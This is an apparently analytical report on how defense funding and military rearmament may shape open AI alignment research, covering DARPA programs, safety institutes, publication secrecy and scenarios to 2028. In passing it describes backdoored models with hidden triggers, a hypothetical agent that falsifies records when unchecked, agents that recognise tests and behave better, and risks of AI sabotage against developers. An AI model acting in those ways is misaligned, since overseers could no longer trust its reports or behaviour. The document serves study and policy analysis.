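*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that about 600 people worked full-time on technical AI safety in 2025 and another 500 on nontechnical work such as policy. The same author had estimated 300 and 100 in 2022. Technical AI safety includes alignment research as well as other subjects, such as resistance to attacks.

The estimates come from listing organizations and judging how many full-time staff each has. This works well for a small institute that does only safety research, but is less reliable for a university center with many interests. One such center was counted at 25 people, but a researcher there commented that perhaps a quarter of them worked on the risks in question. The method can also miss a professor who studies alignment in an ordinary computer science department.

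If the estimates are about right, the number of technical researchers grew by a quarter each year, far more slowly than funding is growing now. New organizations can hire graduates but struggle to find senior people to supervise them. This is the slow-supply case of the earlier wage model, so much of the new funding is likely to go into higher pay.

The field's small size also makes it sensitive to defense hiring. Sixty hires would hardly be noticeable at a company the size of Anduril, but they would equal a tenth of all technical safety researchers. Philanthropists could match the salaries but could not quickly replace 60 experienced people.

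### Comparison with the defense budget

The Pentagon requested $54.6 billion for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group for 2027, about 30 times the highest estimate of philanthropic giving to AI safety in 2026. AI Arsenal's data centers and chips would cost 16 times that estimate. These ratios exaggerate the difference in research funding, because the defense money would mostly buy drones, buildings and hardware. The group's software for "collaborative autonomy" is a fairer comparison. It would get $4.5 billion, more than twice what philanthropists expect to give to all safety work.

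The Pentagon has not yet had the money to outbid the AI safety field, though it easily could if Congress passed its full request. Congress has not funded AI Arsenal or most of the autonomy request. The Pentagon's Alpha-1 projects had $646 million in 2026, and philanthropic giving to AI safety was probably larger, even if Coefficient spends only the $530 million it has announced.

### What defense agencies paid for before 2026

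Defense and intelligence agencies have funded research related to AI safety for about a decade. Most of it began as assurance research, and how much it helps align general models varies widely.

DARPA's Explainable AI program (XAI) ran from 2017 to 2021 and funded ways to show users why a machine learning system had made a recommendation. Many of the results were tied to particular tasks, such as labeling images. But the program also helped pay for research at MIT in which David Bau and his colleagues found individual units in image networks that responded to recognizable things, such as trees. Bau now studies the inner workings of language models at Northeastern University, where he is running a competition with Schmidt Sciences on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. Interpretability is central to alignment research. Bau's career is a good example of spillover from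 defense funding, because DARPA let the researchers publish and civilian funders later took up the subject.

IARPA, which funds research for the intelligence agencies, started a program called TrojAI in 2019 to detect AI models that have been tampered with. For example, an attacker might train a traffic-sign reader to work correctly except when a stop sign has a yellow sticker on it. TrojAI's researchers built detectors to tell such models from clean ones. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tested the detectors and published sets of models for others to try.

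The supply-office agent that falsifies records poses a similar problem, because it also behaves well until some condition changes. However, an attacker's trigger is usually small and deliberate, while an agent that has learned to deceive on its own might react to any sign that nobody is checking. Testers would also have no clean copy of the agent for comparison. TrojAI's methods are a useful starting point for alignment researchers, but a detector that scores well on its tests might still miss a deceptive agent.

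Another DARPA program, GARD, developed defenses against inputs altered to fool a model, such as a patch that hides a vehicle from an image classifier. It left behind public testing tools that help people study attacks on models, including attempts to talk a chatbot out of its rules. The tools do not address models that pursue the wrong goal when nobody is attacking them.

Two later DARPA programs differ more sharply in how useful they are to civilian researchers. Researchers in the AI Quantified program (AIQ) look for mathematical guarantees about what a model can and cannot do, and any they find would apply to civilian models too. In SABER, DARPA is building a team to attack AI-equipped battlefield systems and find their weaknesses. The military needs this work, but a list of weaknesses in a particular drone would help few alignment researchers, even if DARPA could publish it.

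### AI Forge

The newest program, AI Forge, comes much closer to alignment research. DARPA and the NSF created it in 2026 with the US government's AI standards center. It funds university research on interpretability, AI control (keeping systems within the limits their operators set) and resistance to attack. DARPA's research agenda, *AI Forge* (2026), came partly out of a January workshop with eight frontier AI companies and the chief AI officers of more than fifteen defense and intelligence agencies.

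Much of the agenda could have come from an alignment group. It covers reward functions that do not capture what people want, and "goal misgeneralization," in which a model that did well in training fails in a new situation. DARPA also wants tests for deception, noting that capable agents can learn to recognize when they are being tested, and containers designed on the assumption that the agent inside may be untrustworthy. These problems matter as much for an office assistant as for a weapon. Others are more specifically military, such as keeping an agent from carrying data between classification levels.

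DARPA argues that companies neglect such problems because solving them brings no quick profit. If so, AI Forge would fund research that nobody else pays for, and the frontier-scale compute and models it promises would relieve a shortage at universities. The argument is weaker for interpretability and control, which philanthropists and the labs already fund.

Nearly 130 universities answered the AI Forge program's first request for information, according to DARPA's web page *AI Forge*. The organizers also advertised the program on LessWrong, a forum that many alignment researchers read, in the post *Announcing the next phase of AI Forge*. The second round adds assurance as a fourth subject and includes control over AI systems that do research by themselves, according to GovSignals' *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security*.

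Awards are about $1.5 million each and last one year. Twenty of them would cost $30 million, less than a tenth of what Coefficient committed to safety in 2025. A one-year award suits a team that already has a method to test, but not the open-ended work that ARPA's broad grants supported in the 1960s.

AI Forge's results might be fairly open. EverGlade's *DARPA and NSF Launch AI Forge Initiative* (2026), a consultancy's summary, reports that the program expects participants to share their intellectual property with one another, preferably under open-source licenses. Participants could share their work without publishing it, but the Pentagon generally treats research on a university campus as fundamental and leaves it unrestricted. AI Forge is the best evidence so far that rearmament can add to open alignment research, but most of its projects have not had time to publish, and its budget is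 tiny compared with spending on autonomous weapons.

### The public institutes

Britain and the United States both founded AI safety institutes in 2023 and later took the word "safety" out of their names.

| | United Kingdom | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Original name | AI Safety Institute | AI Safety Institute |
| Later names | AI Security Institute (February 2025) | Center for AI Standards and Innovation, CAISI (June 2025); Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, CAISSI (2026) |
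| Focus after the first change | Serious risks such as cyberattacks, weapons and crime; less on bias | Voluntary standards, national security risks and foreign AI models |
| Annual budget | About $80 million | Up to $10 million, as in 2024 |
| Publication in 2026 | 60 new alignment grants | Stopped publishing its research |

*Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News, put the American budget at about an eighth of the British one. The British budget in the table is based on that ratio.

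The British case shows that a shift toward security doesn't have to crowd out alignment research. The institute started the Alignment Project five months after it changed its name. It may have found alignment research easier to justify as security work, since an AI agent that escapes its operators' control is a security problem regardless of why it does so.

In April the government hired a director for the American center and dismissed him within days. His successor resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST, the center's parent body, has since run it as acting director. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the administration had recently asked the center's officials to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that politics could affect the center's findings, while others hope the move will bring it more money and influence.

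Congress has been more supportive but has moved slowly. In June the House Science Committee voted unanimously for a bill that would put the center into law with $20 million a year from 2027, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Jay Obernolte, the Republican who wrote the bill, called that amount insufficient and proposed $100 million, then withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew the right figure. The vote did not authorize any spending. The committee also backed a permanent national computing resource for academic researchers, which Obernolte wants so that advanced AI research does not happen only inside large companies.

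Some civilian safety work is moving toward the Pentagon. In October the president's new Super Intelligence Force assigned the Pentagon's Emil Michael to set up an AI incident reporting system, as Hashim and Irwin reported in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (2026). If he runs it as a military system, researchers outside government may learn less about how AI agents fail than they would from a civilian agency that publishes its data.

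### Is safety research becoming less open?

The number of published AI safety papers can rise even as the share of research that gets published falls. Suppose a lab finishes 40 alignment studies in one year and publishes 32 of them. Three years later it finishes 150 and publishes 60. Its published output has nearly doubled, but the share that outsiders can read has fallen from 80% to 40%. A count of published papers would miss the 90 studies that the lab didn't publish.

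*A Genealogy of AI Safety*, a data set of 323 events and 18 lines of research from 2005 to June 2026, shows that funding and researchers' attention seldom rise together and that one often follows the other by years. Papers published in 2026 therefore reflect the budgets and hiring of earlier years. The data set contains only documented events, so it too leaves out unpublished work.

The rules and decisions of particular organizations provide better evidence. The Financial Times reported in 2025 that Google DeepMind had begun to hold back some papers on generative AI for six months to protect its competitive position. Such a rule targets commercially valuable methods, but it could also delay safety research, because a paper on why a model deceives its users may reveal how the company trained it.

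Reports by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and their risks, provide a rare view of what companies withhold. METR gets access to private information, lets companies remove parts of its reports before publication, and discloses whether the missing parts mattered. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined the risk that AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI might act against their developers. METR said that, apart from exceptions noted in the text, the companies had removed nothing important to the conclusions. In March 2026, METR (2026) also reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by one of its models, and saw five passages that the public did not.

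METR's November assessment, by contrast, examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators could share their main conclusions but not most of the evidence they had found most informative. Anthropic said it had removed confidential information that could speed up other AI developers.

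The conclusions were important enough that outsiders would want to check them. METR found that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It estimated, with substantial uncertainty, that most of the acceleration came from AI's own contribution to research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that its mid-July models posed little catastrophic risk, but METR thought they might already have passed the company's early warning threshold.

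A committee of the British Parliament then asked Anthropic about the missing evidence. On December 4, the company refused to supply it. In *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (2026), Pip White, Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland, accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work." She called the decision a trade-off that the company was still assessing.

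This episode shows that openness can fall without military money, because the Pentagon was not involved. It is weaker evidence of a trend, because METR examined misalignment in the spring and the speed of research in the autumn, and the second subject is closer to a company's most valuable secrets. There is also a safety argument for Anthropic's decision, since publishing ways to speed up AI research could help competitors develop AI faster.

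When a researcher leaves a commercial lab for a classified military program, the public probably loses little if the lab would have kept her results private anyway. As labs withhold more of their research, analysts can attribute less of any later decline in publication to rearmament.

### Have AI safety groups weakened military standards?

Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) argue in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* that the AI safety field has made military systems less safe. Both work at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry. Their claim challenges this section's assumption so far that more safety research is a benefit, whoever pays for it. Some steps in their argument are much stronger than others.

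They start from how engineers make dangerous machines acceptably safe. Society first decides how much risk it will tolerate, and engineers must then show that the machine stays below that limit. Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who had worked on the Manhattan Project, developed this approach during the Cold War. He thought a technical expert in a democracy should measure the risk and leave the choice of limit to the public's representatives. For the most critical equipment, a common standard allows a safety function to fail at most once in every 10,000 times it is needed. Their account of good practice is sound, although militaries have often accepted greater risks in war.

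No government has set such limits for AI, so the labs and safety organizations have set their own. Khlaaf and Myers West think these limits are too loose because the people who set them worry about losing a race with China and about speculative disasters. The labs' safety policies do let companies decide which risks are acceptable. But fear of catastrophe usually leads people to ask for stricter limits, and many safety organizations want AI development to slow down. The criticism applies more to companies that want to sell to the Pentagon than to the field as a whole.

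Khlaaf and Myers West then accuse the field of changing the meaning of established terms. In engineering, a safety case is an evidence-based argument that a particular system is safe enough for a particular use. They object that Google DeepMind's safety framework uses a safety case to set a target, when the target should be set first. They also object that "red-teaming" now often means trying to get harmful answers out of a chatbot, when in computer security it means a realistic attack on an organization. An official who assumes these terms have their established meanings could approve a system that never met the standards they imply.

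They add that general tests cannot show that a model is fit for a military task. Aviation authorities certify a particular aircraft design against particular requirements, and nobody would accept a certificate for vehicles in general. A model's score on puzzles is similarly poor evidence that it can pick out targets. This is their most convincing point, and it applies to alignment research too, because evidence that a model is honest in an office does not show that it can tell a truck from a tank in fog.

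The last step in the argument is that the armed forces have adopted these weaker methods. Khlaaf and Myers West cite Task Force Lima, a Pentagon group that assessed generative AI by its general capabilities and was replaced by an office for rapid experiments. The example is real, but it does not show that safety researchers caused the change, since officials who wanted AI quickly had their own reasons to prefer light testing. The clearest case since then, Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over autonomous warfare, suggests the opposite, because the company wanted a stricter standard than the Pentagon did.

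A defender of alignment research can also reply that the traditional methods are not sufficient alone. To be 95% confident that a system fails less than once in 10,000 uses, testers need about 30,000 trials without a failure. Even that result is weak evidence if the agent can recognize a test and behave better during it. Engineers designed these methods for equipment such as valves and aircraft, which does not change its behavior when observed. Methods for detecting deception could supply the missing evidence. Khlaaf and Myers West themselves acknowledge that systematic safety thinking can improve tests of a model's capabilities.

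AI Forge combines the two approaches. DARPA wants researchers to test agents for deception and drifting goals, and to use the results as part of a broader argument that a system is ready for a particular mission. Alignment research would supplement the established standards.

But the program also justifies the concern about who sets the limits. Some military systems would keep learning from new data while in use, which gives an enemy a chance to corrupt them. DARPA holds that the operational benefits outweigh the risks, and asks researchers to make the practice more secure. In Starr's view of democracy, elected representatives would make that judgment, and the researchers would only measure the danger.

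## Forecasts for open alignment research

Writers who forecast state-led AI have mostly asked who will build the most powerful systems, and much less often who will be able to check them. They call these systems artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that can do nearly any intellectual work a person can, or superintelligence, which means AI that does almost all of this work far better than people.

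### Aschenbrenner's government project

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted that the US government would have some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. In *IV. The Project*, a chapter of his *Situational Awareness*, he argued that superintelligence would decide the military balance, that no startup could protect the technology from Chinese spies, and that elected governments rather than chief executives should command it. He thought nationalization was possible but expected the labs to agree to merge into a joint venture with cloud companies and the government, and to work with the Pentagon much as Boeing and Lockheed Martin do. He predicted that a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site and accept extreme vetting, constant monitoring and less freedom to leave.

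Aschenbrenner favored a single government project partly for safety reasons. He argued that rival companies might race through the most dangerous period, whereas a single project with a clear lead could use part of that lead to solve safety problems. He was not confident that a government would run the project well, but he thought competing startups would do worse. Researchers working under the conditions he described could publish very little, so alignment research might grow inside the project while open alignment research shrank.

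The secret project that Aschenbrenner predicted did not exist by early December 2026. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026), whose writer relied heavily on Claude for the research, graded that prediction as open in mid-2026. It graded his prediction that open-source models would fade as wrong. The best downloadable models were only about three to six months behind the proprietary ones. This weakens his case for a secret project, since secrecy at the leading labs would delay rivals by only months. It also means that alignment researchers outside such a project would still have capable models to study.

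The government is working more closely with the AI labs but has not taken them over. A commission that advises Congress on China formally recommended a "Manhattan Project for AGI" (*America's Superintelligence Project*, 2025). Tucker reported that the administration and AI companies were working on secret safety measures (*As AI models break free, White House works with firms*, 2026). In October, President Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of the new Super Intelligence Force (Carter, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, 2026). But days earlier, Vice President JD Vance had said that the administration preferred working with AI companies to regulating them (Robles, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, 2026).

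### AI 2027 and AI 2040

The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit founded by another former OpenAI researcher, Daniel Kokotajlo, published the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025. In the scenario, the government gradually gains control of a fictional lab, OpenBrain, through its contracts. The Pentagon starts to buy more from the lab in late 2026. In February 2027 officials discuss nationalization, but the president only adds security terms to the Pentagon contract. By May the contract requires a security clearance for everyone who works on the lab's models. Some foreigners lose their jobs or their access. So do people sympathetic to AI safety, who officials fear will become whistleblowers. OpenBrain had promised to show its models to Britain's AI institute before deploying them, but it does not, because it counts only public releases as deployment.

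This scenario is the most specific published forecast of how rearmament could harm open alignment research. The rule it describes would require only a contract clause, not a new law. There is little evidence yet that security officials would single out safety researchers, although the Pentagon did cite Anthropic's public statements as a reason to distrust the company. The NSA's reported plan to require clearances for sensitive cryptography research would be a narrow version of the same rule.

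In February 2026, AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* put progress on the group's measurable predictions for 2025 at about 65% of the forecast pace. After adjusting for slower growth in computing and staff, the group expected the jump from automated coding to superintelligence to happen between mid-2028 and mid-2030 instead of during 2027. METR later found that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed, which suggests that the February estimate may be too slow. The leading American labs were zero to two months apart, compared with three to nine in the scenario. A closer race makes it harder for the government to pick one lab and build a project around it.

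The AI Futures Project's next scenario, *AI 2040*, came out in July 2026 and is a recommendation rather than a prediction. In this scenario, the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence until 2040. They would also publish what happens in the data centers that train frontier models, including training methods and alignment techniques, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. Such forecasts can influence the people they describe. Vance has read *AI 2027*, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

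### Deterrence and a single Western project

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, expected rivals to stop any country that tried to dominate the world through AI. A state that saw a rival close to superintelligence would sabotage the project, first with covert cyberattacks and in the extreme case with strikes on data centers. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and argues that it already describes the AI powers' situation because data centers are easy to attack. It also recommends that states keep dangerous AI from terrorists and use AI to strengthen their own economies and armed forces.

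If they are right, a secret national project would be risky for the country that built it, since rivals who could not see inside might assume the worst. Publishing safety research would be one way to reassure them. But *Against racing to AGI* (2025) objects that deterrence could itself lead to war, because missiles would be the only remaining threat if AI projects became hard to sabotage covertly. Governments have not settled on this or any other framework. Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) interviewed senior national security leaders on OpenAI's behalf for *AI and International Security* and found no consensus on what stability would require. None of the interviewees felt able to predict the future of AI with confidence.

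In *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), the research group Forethought guessed that it would be harmful overall for governments to merge the Western labs, mainly because one project would concentrate too much power, but it was very uncertain. A merger would end racing between Western labs, but China might speed up in response. A merger could also make American politicians less willing to pause, since the project's purpose would be to beat China.

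Forethought also argued that a single project is not inevitable, because rising costs reduce the number of projects but not necessarily to one, and a government can protect its interests through contracts and partnerships. Since 2024, the Pentagon has replaced one supplier with several competing ones, which supports this view so far.

Forethought pointed out that competition also gives labs reasons to be open. They examine each other's systems and publish safety research to look more responsible than their competitors. A single project would lose that reason to publish, and fewer outside experts could expose its mistakes. Aschenbrenner, who argued that a single project would be able to take more care, may therefore be right about the amount of safety research but wrong about its quality.

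### Can labs publish alignment methods without speeding up AI?

*Private Capabilities, Public Alignment*, a post on LessWrong, proposes that states compromise by keeping their most capable models secret while publishing the code, training procedures and tests they use for alignment. It argues that alignment methods protect against losing control of AI but do not help anyone build a larger model or win a war. It also argues that everyone benefits if a rival adopts these methods, because the rival's AI becomes safer. The post describes this as trading "one second of lead time" for ten minutes on the doomsday clock, but does not estimate either quantity.

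The claim is true of only some methods, as the post partly concedes. Its example of a mixed method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and the developer trains the model to produce the kind they prefer. This made models better at following instructions, and therefore much more useful as products.

| Alignment method | How it could help a rival build or use AI | Other risk of publishing it |
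|---|---|---|
| Tests for deception | Very little | Developers could train models to pass them |
| Tools for seeing inside a model | Somewhat, by showing why training failed | Details may reveal how the lab trained the model |
| Systems that monitor agents | Somewhat, by making it safer to give agents more work | Attackers learn what the monitor misses |
| Training with human feedback | A great deal | Few others |

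The claim that alignment does not help to win wars is even weaker. Amodei refused to allow Claude in autonomous warfare partly because it was not reliable enough. If alignment researchers made AI models reliable enough for this use, an army could deploy them sooner. Publishing the method could then help a rival's military do the same, even if it made no model more intelligent.

For mixed methods, the post suggests removing the details that would help rivals. But outsiders may then be unable to reproduce or check the result, so the research would hardly be open. *AI 2040* avoids this problem by publishing capability methods too, but that requires a deal with China that each side can verify. Without such a deal, it would be sensible to publish tests and most interpretability research by default and to decide on training methods case by case. Giving up a little of the lead is probably worthwhile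 where a rival's accident would harm everyone. An independent body would have to make those decisions because, as the post acknowledges, security agencies will not publish voluntarily.

### Three scenarios for the end of 2028

The scenarios below describe where American military money for AI might go over the next two years. The likelihoods are the author's judgment. If the last two both happened, the outcome would count as classified development.

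| Scenario | What would have to be true by the end of 2028 | Historical pattern | Likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons, drones and data centers | Neither of the conditions below | The moon program and Strategic Computing | 65–80% |
| Open university research as well | The Pentagon spends at least $100 million a year on open alignment research at universities | ARPA's early AI grants | 10–25% |
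| Classified frontier development | A leading lab trains its best models mainly with cleared staff at secure sites | The Manhattan Project | 5–15% |

#### Weapons, drones and data centers

This is the most likely outcome because it continues current spending priorities. The 2027 request already favors prototypes and equipment over early research, and the Senate's bill puts its extra money into munitions and drones. Even if Congress rejects most of the new spending, the rest is likely to follow the same pattern.

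The effect on talent depends heavily on the amount of funding, and therefore on what happens to the reconciliation money. This estimate assumes that a fifth of the money for "collaborative autonomy" pays for AI specialists at $400,000 each, including overhead, and that 5% of them come from alignment research. The full request would then create about 2,250 jobs and take about 110 alignment researchers, or almost a fifth of the estimated 600 people in technical AI safety. If officials instead divided the $3 billion that Senate appropriators found for the drone program in the same proportions as the full request, it would create about 125 jobs and take about six alignment researchers. The assumptions about salaries, spending and recruitment are rough.

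AI Arsenal at full size could make rented chips scarcer for a few years, while a small version would hardly affect supply. Safety work would shift toward assurance, and much of it would stay unpublished because the usual exemption for university research doesn't cover prototypes. The frontier labs would adapt more models for military customers, but these contracts are too small to change the labs' overall priorities on their own.

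The moon program helped contractors grow but had few benefits for other industries, and Strategic Computing made researchers work toward demonstrations. Open alignment research would probably continue to grow in this scenario, because philanthropists and the labs pay for most of it, but it would grow more slowly than it otherwise could.

#### Open university research as well

AI Forge would have to become a much larger program, with awards that last several years. At its current award size, $100 million would pay for about 67 projects. If each employed three researchers, that would create about 200 posts, equal to a third of the technical safety researchers in 2025. In the earlier wage model, the field would gain about 40 researchers if supply responds slowly and 160 if it responds quickly, and people from other groups would fill the remaining posts.

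Universities would also gain access to compute and frontier models, which few of them can afford. Their research would move toward subjects that matter to both military and civilian users, such as interpretability, deception and control of agents. Most of the results would be public, as long as the Pentagon treated the work as fundamental research. The labs could adopt the best methods, and customers could use published tests to compare the labs' models more easily.

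ARPA's early grants are an encouraging precedent because they paid for students and let researchers change direction. But DARPA cut its support for university computing after 2001, even though its overall computing budget grew, and the administration wants to cut basic research and the NSF, DARPA's partner in AI Forge. The scenario is still realistic because Congress has resisted similar cuts before and $100 million is a tiny part of a defense budget.

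#### Classified frontier development

A lab might accept this arrangement after a major theft of its models, an AI-assisted attack or a breakthrough with obvious military uses. Foreign researchers and people who refuse military work would have to leave the project or move to other tasks. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member quoted in *Private Capabilities, Public Alignment*, expected publication restrictions to lead a significant number of researchers to work elsewhere. Open alignment groups could hire some of those who left, so they might gain staff even as they lost access to the most capable models.

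If the government concentrated compute in one project, everyone else would have less. In *AI 2027*, officials plan to use the Defense Production Act to give OpenBrain the data centers of weaker American companies, which would raise its share of the world's AI compute from 20% to 50%. Researchers outside the project would study older or downloadable models, and their methods might not work on the project's secret ones. Officials would have strong reasons to pay for alignment research inside the project, since a deceptive system could act against its own government. But they would also decide which risks were acceptable, with little outside criticism.

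The lack of government action so far does not rule out this outcome, as the Manhattan Project shows. According to Aschenbrenner, Enrico Fermi at first received only $6,000 for his research, but the government began a full-scale effort in December 1941. A repeat is unlikely by 2028 because the labs earn nearly all their money from civilian customers and employ many foreigners, their rivals would continue to sell similar models, and Congress has not funded even the first government data centers. A narrower rule, covering subjects such as cryptography or cyberattacks, is much more likely and could occur in any of the scenarios.

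### Where the historical comparisons may mislead

Pruet and colleagues thought the early Cold War, when new weapons forced governments to rethink security from scratch, might be the closest parallel to the present. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, argues that nuclear comparisons are misdirecting AI policy.

Private companies now spend far more on AI than governments do, and alignment researchers can also get money from philanthropists. Military grants are therefore less likely to transform the field than ARPA's were, and losing them would do less damage. The findings on crowding in may also apply poorly here, because they come mostly from industries where the government was a large customer. But secrecy could spread faster than in the past, because companies already keep much of their research private and a government would only have to extend their rules.

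The other difference is that AI agents do a growing share of research. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues reported that AI agents working as alignment researchers at Anthropic had reduced ten measurable failures in small open models. These included deception and sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. The agents' best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers.

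Methods that work on measurable failures in small models may not stop a far more capable system from hiding its aims. Choosing which problems to study may also be harder to automate. In February 2026, the AI Futures Project judged that AI was helping a lot with coding but less with other parts of AI research. *AI 2027* predicts that research judgment will be harder to train than coding because feedback is slower and there is less training data.

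Even so, automation changes which shortages delay research most. Suppose a safety project needs six weeks of coding and analysis and four weeks of running experiments. The table shows how long the project would take with twice the staff or twice the compute, if both kinds of work divide evenly. In the second row, AI agents do the coding and analysis in half a week, and doubling the staff halves that time again.

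| | Original resources | Twice the staff | Twice the compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| People do the coding and analysis | 10 weeks | 7 weeks | 8 weeks |
| AI agents do the coding and analysis | 4.5 weeks | 4.25 weeks | 2.5 weeks |

The group would gain far more from compute than from new colleagues if it had AI agents, though the reverse would hold without them. *AI 2027* makes the same assumption, since its fictional company OpenBrain loses staff to a clearance rule without slowing down much. The group would also need access to models strong enough to do the work, so limiting the best agents to cleared users could slow open alignment research even if no researcher changed jobs. A military purchase that made GPUs scarcer could have a similar effect.

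Such a field would depend less on its number of researchers, but could depend more on particular people. If agents can run experiments but can't reliably choose good questions, losing one senior researcher to a classified program may do more harm than losing several junior ones. The pace of this change is uncertain. IFP's *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D* concludes that there is good evidence of rapid progress toward fully automated AI research, but much less understanding of how much it would speed up AI development or what risks it would bring.

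### Indicators for the next two years

The indicators in the table would separate the scenarios before the end of 2028. The thresholds are also the author's judgment.

| Indicator | Sign of weapons, drones and data centers | Sign of open university research | Sign of classified development |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic research (6.1) appropriations | At or below the $2.15 billion request | Above the $2.35 billion of 2026 | Little information |
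| AI Forge | Ends after one-year awards | Multi-year awards and a budget near $100 million | Awards move to cleared contractors |
| Publication-review clauses in university AI contracts | Common in testing and prototype work | Rare, with written exemptions as standard | Extended to alignment research |
| Clearance rules at frontier labs | Only for staff on military contracts | Only for staff on military contracts | For staff who train the main models |
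| Outside access to the strongest models | Mostly unchanged | More universities get access | Only cleared evaluators get access |
| Safety papers with reproducible methods | Stable share | Rising share | Falling share, especially for frontier models |
| Funding for AI Arsenal | Most of the request | Some capacity open to universities | Secure sites host a lab's training runs |

The strongest sign of classified development would be a lab requiring clearances for all its model developers, because it would have little commercial reason to do so. Basic research appropriations are easy to find but are weak evidence, since most of the money has nothing to do with AI. The size and length of AI Forge awards would be better evidence about alignment research.

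No organization regularly measures how many safety papers others can reproduce. A researcher could check a random sample of 100 papers each year to see whether each provides its code, its data and a model that outsiders can use. The sample should separate papers on small models from those on frontier models, because growth in easily reproduced work on small models could hide declining openness in frontier research. The sample would still miss work that labs never publish. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* suggests that frontier companies publicly report how far they have automated their own research, which would help outsiders judge how much research they are missing.

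Commercial secrecy could produce several of the same signs as rearmament, but comparing labs would help distinguish the two causes. OpenAI and Google have classified agreements with the Pentagon, while the Pentagon excludes Anthropic's models from its systems. If all three labs published a smaller share of their safety research, competition would be the more likely cause. If the share fell mainly at OpenAI and Google, and mostly in subjects their military customers care about, the evidence that military money was responsible would be much stronger. The comparison is imperfect because Anthropic also cooperates with the NSA and has commercial secrets, but better evidence is unlikely to be available by 2028.
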